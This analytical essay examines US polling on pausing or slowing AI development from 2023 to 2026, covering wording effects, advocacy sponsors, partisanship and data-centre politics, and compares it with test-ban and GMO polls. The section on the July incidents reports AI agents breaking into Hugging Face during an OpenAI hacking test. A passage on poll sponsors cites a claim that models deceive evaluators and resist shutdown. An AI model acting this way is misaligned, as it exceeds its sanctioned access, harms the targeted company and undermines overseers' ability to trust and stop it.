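Verasight, a polling company that paid for its own survey, asked 1,509 American adults about a pause between 30 July and 4 August 2025. Its question described a proposal by "some experts" to halt work temporarily on AI systems able to outdo people at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in force, and asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives these results:

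| Answer | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 36.1% |
| Somewhat favour | 30.6% |
| Not sure | 16.9% |
| Somewhat oppose | 11.3% |
| Strongly oppose | 5.0% |

In all, 67% were in favour and 16% were against. Among those who took a side, support was 80%. Strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by seven to one.

Several parts of the wording probably raised support. The question credited the idea to experts and mentioned no expert who disagreed. It also presented the pause as temporary and limited to systems that can outperform people at most tasks, so supporters could expect to keep the AI tools they already used. The condition for ending the pause, "until stronger regulations are in place", was also vague. A supporter might have been satisfied with a new law after a month or might have wanted a worldwide licensing system first.

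The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published the open letter of March 2023, commissioned a longer survey. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, interviewed 2,000 adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. This condition is much harder to meet than Verasight's, which a parliament could meet by passing a law, because nobody has agreed what would prove an AI system safe. Support was still about the same, which suggests that people responded more to the general idea of a pause than to the condition for ending it.

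FLI gave respondents more background than Verasight did. It described "Expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "Superhuman AI" as systems that far exceed the best human performance in nearly all mental work. For each, it added that people disagreed about whether companies should develop the technology, with supporters promising benefits and critics warning of risks. This is more balanced than Verasight's question. But FLI also told respondents that many researchers thought Superhuman AI could follow Expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", which may have alarmed them.

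Respondents rated lists of benefits and risks, and some seem to have found the questions confusing. For each risk, they said whether it was a good or bad reason *not* to develop the technology. For the possible extinction of humanity, 66% called it a good reason not to develop Superhuman AI and 23% called it a bad one. Some of the 23% may consider the danger far-fetched, but others probably lost track of the double negative and meant that extinction would be bad. If so, the survey understates how many people took the risks seriously.

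FLI also sorted people by how they thought companies should develop each technology. It counted them as "not bought in" if they wanted no development, or wanted it only after someone confirmed the technology could be controlled and made safe, and as "bought in" if they were content with normal business processes or wanted development as quickly as possible.

| Technology | Not bought in | Ambiguous | Bought in |
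|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 56% | 22% | 17% |
| Superhuman AI | 64% | 16% | 16% |

The report's summary puts support for Expert-level AI at just under one in ten people, but its detailed profile puts it at 17%. Other groups' accounts also change the meaning of the results. Public Citizen writes that 57% "reject" Expert-level AI under current conditions, counting 17% who would never develop it and 40% who think it "should be halted" until proven safe. In FLI's wording, the second group accepts development once someone has confirmed that the technology is safe. That is compatible with wanting a halt, but most countries apply the same condition to new medicines.

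In FLI's survey, too, three policies had more support than an immediate pause: slow, heavily regulated development, regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and regulation like that for software. Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. Public Citizen reports 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for the pause, so at least 37% supported both. Many people evidently saw the pause as one of several acceptable forms of caution. The survey can't show how many would choose the pause over strict regulation if they could have only one.

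The pause ranked among the three most popular approaches for women, people without a college degree, people in households with incomes below $50,000 and people who scored low on a quiz about what AI can already do. It did not rank in the top three for people who scored high, even though, according to FLI, people who knew more about AI's abilities took its risks more seriously and were more likely to favour strong regulation.

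### Slowing AI without stopping it

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, a week before AP-NORC's poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. This is the clearest evidence that thinking AI is developing too fast doesn't mean wanting to stop it. If both samples represent the same public, nearly all of the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast did not want to stop it completely.

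CBS explains this preference by noting that most people thought the country needed AI to compete and many hoped for medical and scientific discoveries. Similarly, 83% of FLI's respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI.

The CBS result is consistent with the majorities for a pause. Verasight asked about a temporary halt to systems that outperform people, and FLI asked about a halt that would end once safety was proven. Someone who favoured either halt could still choose "slow down" over stopping AI completely in the CBS poll. Opposition to the most powerful systems is stronger than opposition to AI in general, since 30% of FLI's respondents thought nobody should ever develop Superhuman AI.

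AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, reached the same conclusion from his polls in 2024, although his group campaigns for caution. He told TIME that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option" and that people wanted a "third way" between a stop and unrestricted development by industry. He said they overwhelmingly chose this middle course when AIPI's polls offered it. Their choice probably reflects real opinion, but people are drawn to a moderate option between two extremes on almost any subject.

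### Competition with China and an international halt

Pollsters have asked about competition with China in several ways, and support for caution has varied less than one might expect. In late June 2024, AIPI asked 1,040 people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" that prevented the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach.

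AIPI's question included a national security argument for the careful option, which gave people worried about foreign enemies a reason to choose it. Fox News asked a fairer question in December 2025. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm asked 1,001 registered voters for the network whether they preferred careful development to manage risks to the United States or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

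CBS nevertheless found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. The two results are consistent if people want the United States to stay ahead, but not regardless of the risks. Fox's respondents had to choose between caution and speed, whereas CBS's could ask for both. CBS's respondents may also have assumed that the United States would stay ahead at a slower pace.

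AP-NORC asked about competition with China in a third way, by having people rate how important various goals should be for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats. Competition looks much less popular in this poll than in the CBS one, though people can want their country to stay ahead and still think other goals matter more.

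A question about slowing American AI while staying ahead of China differs from one about an agreed halt. Verasight's question doesn't specify whether Chinese companies would also pause, so someone who would accept a pause only if China joined could truthfully answer yes or no. FLI's report describes its pause without mentioning other countries. As with Gallup's questions on nuclear tests in 1957 and 1958, answers could change if the questions specified whether other countries would pause too.

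FLI's survey suggests that such people exist. In it, 60% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least

$$60\%+64\%-100\%=24\%$$

of the public held both views. Some may have thought the danger outweighed the competition. Others may have imagined that rivals would pause too, and would drop their support if they learned otherwise.

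In 2024, AIPI came closer to an international question by asking whether the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, or build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. TIME reports that 50% chose the first option and 23% the second, leaving 27% who chose neither or were unsure.

Of these questions, this one comes closest to proposing a worldwide halt, and it drew less support than Verasight's pause. But in the first option, the United States would impose the halt on everyone, rather than stopping alone or by agreement. It would do this through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements", which sound much milder than stopping every country. Respondents who chose this option could have been endorsing the restrictions, the worldwide halt or American dominance.

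*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* averages responses to three statements about banning AI technologies. Two refer to a global ban, one on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans and the other on developing sentience in AI. The third is about banning AI smarter than humans and doesn't mention other countries. The average therefore can't show whether making a ban global raises support for it.

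Figures from other countries mostly concern regulation. Axios cites a KPMG study from February 2023 in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and a separate survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on the use of AI. In AIPI's American poll in July 2023, 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. These questions differ too much to rank the countries, and a British person who wants AI laws may still be happy with the pace of development. KPMG also found that 45% of people in Britain, 49% in the United States and 86% in China were confident in governments' ability to regulate AI.

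### Polls for advocacy groups and for others

The most similar pairs of questions show no consistent gap in support for slowing down AI between polls by AIPI or FLI and other polls. A sceptic might expect the AIPI and FLI polls to find more support, because both organisations want governments to be careful with AI.

| What people supported | Poll for an advocacy group | Other poll |
|---|---|---|
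| Slowing AI down | 72% (AIPI, July 2023) | 66% (Ipsos, March 2026) |
| Caution over speed, with foreign rivals mentioned | 75% in each party (AIPI, June 2024) | 80% (Fox News, December 2025) |
| A pause until a condition is met | 64% (FLI, autumn 2025) | 67% (Verasight, summer 2025) |

In two of the three pairs, the poll without an advocacy sponsor found more support. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and the polls are up to three years apart, so a shift in opinion may have hidden a sponsor's influence. Still, if AIPI and FLI had produced their majorities through slanted questions, Fox News and Verasight would be unlikely to have found majorities of the same size.

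Polls without an advocacy sponsor may not be worded neutrally either. Verasight's question presented only the experts' proposal, and the Axios Harris poll linked speed with errors. Sponsors also influence polling by choosing the subject. A group that wants AI slowed will ask about slowing it, but seldom about which benefits people would give up in return. AIPI's 2026 report on voters does include the objection that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China", followed by the reply that advanced models already deceive evaluators and resist shutdown in controlled tests.

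The sponsors' summaries are less reliable than their percentages. The polls Public Citizen lists mostly show support for regulation, safety tests and slower development, and CBS did not find a majority for stopping AI. Yet Public Citizen introduces the list by claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment".

Sponsors also differ in how honestly they present the precision of their polls. FLI gives a margin of error of 2.2 points for its 2,000 interviews, which is what the standard formula produces for a simple random sample of that size. But FLI weighted its sample to match the population, and weighting usually increases the error. AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people and gives a margin of 2.9 points. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from a June survey of 1,007 likely voters on web panels, gives 4.2 points where the simple formula would give 3.1.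 A margin of 4.2 points is what a simple random sample of only

$$\frac{1.96^2\times 0.25}{0.042^2}\approx 544$$

people would have. AIPI is more cautious than FLI on this point. None of this threatens a majority of two-thirds, but it matters for anyone who wants to read a trend into changes of 3 or 4 points.

### Change over time

Before the 2023 open letter, researchers mostly asked whether people supported AI at all. *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that 41% of Americans supported the development of AI in 2018 and 22% opposed it. Its author repeated nearly the same question weekly from 2020 through 2022. In 82 weeks, the average answer was never below the midpoint between opposition and support. Comparing these results with the 2026 polls on the pace of AI development can't show that Americans turned against AI, because someone can support a technology and think it is developing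 too fast.

The AIMS survey of 2023 and Pew's poll of February 2026 are easier to compare, since both asked about pace and both counted people who were not sure. The share who said "too fast" rose 14 points, from 49% to 63%, while the share who were content with the pace fell from 30% to 19%. Excluding people who were not sure, "too fast" rose from 60% to 75%. The 14-point rise is far too large to be due to chance. Part of it may come from the wording, which changed from "fine" to "about the right pace", or from the AIMS survey's unusual subject, but Americans probably did become more worried about the pace.

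Support for slowing AI was 72% in AIPI's 2023 poll and 66% in Ipsos's 2026 survey. AIPI asked people to choose between slowing down and speeding up, while Ipsos asked whether they agreed that AI needed to slow down, so the drop is weak evidence that opinion changed.

Polling on related subjects found that concern about AI grew during the past year. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. Some of the increase came from people making up their minds. Among those with an opinion, the shares rose less, from 82% to 85% on regulation and from 63% to 70% on education.

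The longer trend is less regular. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. Over part of the same period, Fox News found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 63% in December 2025. People may have seen more benefits in AI while also worrying more about it. Either way, the increase between the AIMS survey and Pew's poll may not have been steady.

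Growing worry among young adults may explain why polls disagree on whether older or younger people are more concerned about the pace of AI. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 91% of baby boomers preferred slower, more careful development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. By September 2026, people under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, but Fox found that worry had grown fastest among voters under 30, by 13 points in two years. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

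A party divide may also be opening. Democrats and Republicans gave identical answers to AIPI's question about a careful approach in 2024. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. By then President Trump had argued against slowing AI, which could have influenced his supporters. The difference could also come from the wording, because almost everyone favors being "careful" and AIPI's question may have hidden a disagreement that a question about pace reveals. A CBS poll taken a week before AP-NORC's found that views of AI didn't closely follow party.

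## How the AI results compare with the test-ban and GMO polls

About two-thirds of Americans support a conditional pause in AI development, close to the share who favoured an agreed halt to nuclear tests in the 1950s. When pollsters ask people to name the country's main problem, AI comes up even less often than nuclear testing did. In July 2026, fewer than 1% of respondents gave an answer about technology (Gallup, 2026). Americans feel more strongly about AI data centres. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reported that seven in ten opposed having one near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

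### Which questions match

The table lists each type of AI question beside the closest questions from the test-ban and GMO polls. A dash means there is no close match.

| Question | AI, United States | Nuclear tests, United States, 1955–1963 | GMOs, Europe, 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is development too fast? | 64% yes (AP-NORC, 2026) | – | – |
| Is it worrying or dangerous? | 63% extremely or very worried (Fox News, 2025) | 52% saw "real danger" in fallout (Gallup, 1957) | 78% of the decided public thought GM food risky (Eurobarometer, 1999) |
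| Should it go ahead at all? | 41% for, 22% against (2018) | 80% for, 15% against (NORC, 1955) | 21% for GM food, 24% against (Eurobarometer, whole public, 1999) |
| Should it stop, whatever others do? | Very few want a complete stop (CBS News, 2026) | 15% (NORC, 1955); 28% (Gallup, 1958) | – |
| Should it stop until a condition is met? | 64% (FLI, 2025); 67% (Verasight, 2025) | – | 77% of Britons, on growing GM crops (MORI, 1998) |
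| Should it stop if rivals stop too? | – | 65% (NORC, 1955); 64% (Gallup, 1957); 73% (Harris, 1963) | – |
| Would you accept it near you or in your food? | About 70% against a local data centre (Jones, 2026) | – | 51% of Britons found GM ingredients "unacceptable" (Greenberg, 1998) |
| What is the country's main problem? | Under 1% named technology (Gallup, July 2026) | 1–3% named testing (Gallup, 1959) | – |

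Of the test-ban and GMO questions, MORI's British question on GMOs is the most similar to Verasight's on an AI pause. Both described a temporary halt with a vague condition and gave no argument against it. The British government stayed out of the European block even though 77% favoured a halt, so a large majority on this kind of question does not guarantee that a government will act.

The most informative test-ban question, about a halt agreed between countries, has no good counterpart in the AI polls. AIPI's 2024 question came closest, but it was about a halt that the United States would impose on every other country.

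Even the matched percentages should be compared with care. The Eurobarometer and the polls of the 1950s used face-to-face interviews, while FLI and AIPI used online samples. People may be more willing to agree with an interviewer in person than with a statement on a screen. If so, the older polls overstate support for whatever the interviewer proposed.

The treatment of undecided people can make more difference than decades of change. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked by telephone about building an AI data centre in the respondent's community, and 65% opposed it while 24% supported it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a mostly online survey from February and March, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. The two opposition figures are 16 points apart. Among people who took a side, however, they nearly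 agree:

$$\frac{65}{65+24}\approx 73\%,\qquad \frac{49}{49+21}=70\%.$$

AP-NORC's 64% is a share of almost everyone interviewed, so it isn't comparable with the Eurobarometer's 53% against GM food in 1999, which is a share of only the people who had made up their minds. The Eurobarometer's figure for the whole public, 24%, isn't comparable either, because the survey's narrow definition of an opponent lowers it.

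People could also picture a nuclear explosion or a tin of tomato paste, whereas the meaning of "advanced AI" depends on the pollster or the respondent. People seem to feel more strongly about concrete things. More people strongly oppose a local data centre (48%) than strongly support Verasight's pause (36%), although a data centre also has local drawbacks that a pause does not.

### How much AI matters to voters

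Every month Gallup asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In its telephone poll of 1,200 adults from 1 to 19 July 2026, the most common answer was the government or poor leadership (28%), followed by immigration (12%) and the cost of living (11%). Gallup has no category for AI. The nearest one, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April but was below that in July.

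Some people who worry about AI probably named something else. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might have said "unemployment", which 1% mentioned. Even if all of that 1% were thinking of AI, the total would still be under 2%. Respondents could also give several answers (the percentages add up to 133%), so a person could mention AI without putting it first.

Closed questions give very different results, as they did with hydrogen bomb tests. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* describes a 2026 survey by Chapman University in which more than 1,200 people responded to a series of possible fears. About 52% feared that AI would harm the political process, and about 50% feared that it would harm the economy. Corrupt officials, at 61%, were the only fear clearly above the rest of the top ten. The AI figures are high for something almost nobody brings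 up unprompted, but respondents could express as many fears as they liked.

The midterm elections of November 2026 offer a harder test, though mainly of data centres. Before the vote, an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters in its exit poll. By comparison, 17% of Minnesotans called hydrogen bomb tests a major issue for them in 1956. But voters can have many major factors, and the economy and the state of democracy ranked first and second in the exit poll (CBS News, 2026).

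Voters can call an issue a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. Most people who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published in Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, treats the exit polls as proof of the issue's importance. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is the best evidence against its headline.

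*Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. That is plausible, but Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to use the message. Individual wins are weak evidence that the message helped. Sherrod Brown, elected to the Senate in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year.

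The same problem affects a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, an advocacy group, publicised the result (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, 2026) and had an interest in showing that the issue wins votes. A lead on one issue also means little unless it is compared with the party's lead on others.

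Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of opposition to advanced AI. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. All three problems would remain if companies stopped training more powerful models but kept building data centres for existing ones. However, CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centres.

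Local voters did impose their own halts. Reason counts 41 data centre measures on local ballots, most for bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and the side opposed to data centres won all but two. These votes avoid the usual doubts about poll wording because voters decided on the policy itself. However, they mostly took place where opposition was already strong enough to force a vote, and the measures restrict where companies can build, not what they can develop.

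### Knowledge, use and party

Americans encounter AI in their daily lives, which was never true of nuclear tests. In the Annenberg survey, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. In 1955, only 17% of Americans could explain what fallout was, and in 1999 only 35% of Europeans answered the Eurobarometer's tomato question correctly.

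Those older figures come from tests of knowledge, while the AI figures are people's ratings of their own knowledge and depend on the rating scale. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% claimed to know a great deal or a good amount. Graham found that awareness of nuclear weapons was very high but detailed knowledge was very low. The same may well be true of AI, but self-ratings can't show it.

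Americans' views of AI have worsened as more of them have used it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The share who were very concerned barely varied with education, whereas college graduates in the 1950s were more supportive of nuclear testing than other people.

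Polls on AI and jobs closely resemble the fallout polls. Seventy percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Graham thought that fallout had little effect on support for testing partly because people saw it as a danger to future generations. A threat to other people's jobs may likewise give people little reason to demand a halt.

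Democrats and Republicans are moderately divided on AI, but majorities of both parties gave the same answer in two polls. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The partisan gap widens when pollsters name politicians, as it did with Stevenson and Eisenhower in 1956. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump had. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought so. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but nearly three times the gap on whether there was too little regulation. Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet, and the Los Angeles Times reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither.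 In Europe, opinion on GM food divided most clearly by country.

### Opinion before and after the July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI and Anthropic then made further disclosures. These incidents could plausibly have affected public opinion on AI as the Bravo accident had affected awareness of fallout.

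Answers on the pace of AI barely moved. YouGov found 65% saying "too quickly" at the start of June, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September. The two pollsters offered different choices, which could hide a change of a few points but not a large one. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll, 1% of respondents named technology in August and September, up from less than 1% in the previous three months, though that rise could be due to rounding.

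*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. But Quinnipiac had already found a 9-point rise in a similar fear by March, so much of the increase probably came before the incidents.

Graham argued that the general public reacts in short bursts of attention to events that the media report. Such a burst might already have passed by September. The incidents also took place on computers and caused no physical harm, unlike the fallout that reached the Lucky Dragon. People who already thought AI was moving too fast may also have become more alarmed, which the pace question couldn't measure. The Verasight and FLI polls date from 2025, so they can't show whether the incidents raised support for a pause.

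### AI policy by level, timing and influence

President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Whether his position matches majority opinion depends on the poll. It conflicts with the majorities for a conditional pause but is consistent with the CBS finding that most Americans want to develop AI faster than China. Opinion is clearer on how Trump has handled AI in general, with 67% telling AP-NORC that they disapproved.

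On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The accord is voluntary and doesn't slow AI development. Quinnipiac had found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and Annenberg had found 65%. The accord meets that demand only weakly because it relies on companies to control themselves, and just 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses at least "some" to use AI responsibly.

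States have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reported in April 2026. The act is closer to what majorities say they want, though it regulates development without pausing it. Annenberg found that 52% would rather the federal government took the lead.

The nearest thing to a pause on AI development has come from a company, OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, it paused the training of its latest models in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Like the pause in FLI's survey, this one would end when a safety condition is met. But OpenAI chose the condition and judges whether it has been met, and the pause does not bind its competitors.

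The timing test is of little use in explaining any of these decisions. Most Americans already preferred slowing AI to speeding it up in July 2023, and the polls were flat in the months before the accord and OpenAI's pause. The accord and the pause both came soon after the incidents, which explain their timing much better than public opinion does.

There is little evidence that the AI polls influenced decisions. Jack Clark of Anthropic commented on AIPI's poll in 2023, so at least one company's leadership knew that the public wanted slower development, but his comment doesn't show that the company acted on the poll. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for pausing. There is better evidence that opinion mattered in the debate over data centres. Before the midterms, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were doing poorly with voters, and candidates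 began to talk about other things. Politicians were evidently watching opinion, but they were looking at whether the issue won votes, which is a stricter test than whether people agreed with them.

### Why no government pause has followed

On Graham's ladder, support of 60% to 69% influences policy even when powerful agencies resist, and support of 70% to 79% drives the decision. Support for an AI pause in the polls falls in the first range. By December 2026, however, no government had imposed a general pause.

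One reading is that the ladder is wrong, or at least doesn't apply beyond the arms control decisions Graham used to build it. The opponents of a test ban he described were mostly agencies that answered to the president. With AI, the president leads the resistance, and wealthy companies have a direct stake in continuing development. The ladder also implies that only a popular president can defy even a bare majority, but Trump is unpopular on this issue. AI's low salience doesn't explain the mismatch, because Americans rarely named nuclear testing as a major problem either.

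Graham could answer that the ladder has no deadline. NORC found 65% for an agreed halt in March 1955, and the testing moratorium began three years and seven months later. December 2026 is three years and five months after AIPI's first poll on slowing AI, and only sixteen months after Verasight's poll on a pause. Graham also held that influence depends on whether activists understand public opinion and use language that fits it, so a large majority may not be enough. These defences are reasonable, but they make the ladder almost impossible to refute, because a defender can attribute any failure to too little time or clumsy campaigning.

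The other reading is that a pause has less support than the headlines suggest once people learn what it would involve. If the American government acted alone, its pause would be a unilateral halt, and only 15% to 28% of Americans supported one of those for nuclear tests. In FLI's survey, at least 24% of the public both supported an immediate pause and considered foreign competition a good reason to develop AI. If just those people withdrew their support on learning that China would carry on, it would fall to

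$$64\%-24\%=40\%,$$

a level at which Graham expects little influence. The true overlap could be larger, and some of these people would surely still want the pause.

Fox News's poll counts against a collapse that large. Its question mentioned staying ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten voters still chose careful development. But careful development is much less drastic than a pause, so the result doesn't show that a majority would support a pause while China continued. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample that Chinese companies would pause too and the other half that they wouldn't.

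Question wording is the better explanation for why there has been no AI pause, because the same condition sharply divided opinion on nuclear tests. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of binding federal regulation. Between 65% and 74% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, want more regulation, and a law can regulate companies without stopping them or giving China the lead. The federal government had the public support that Graham's ladder requires but settled for a voluntary accord.
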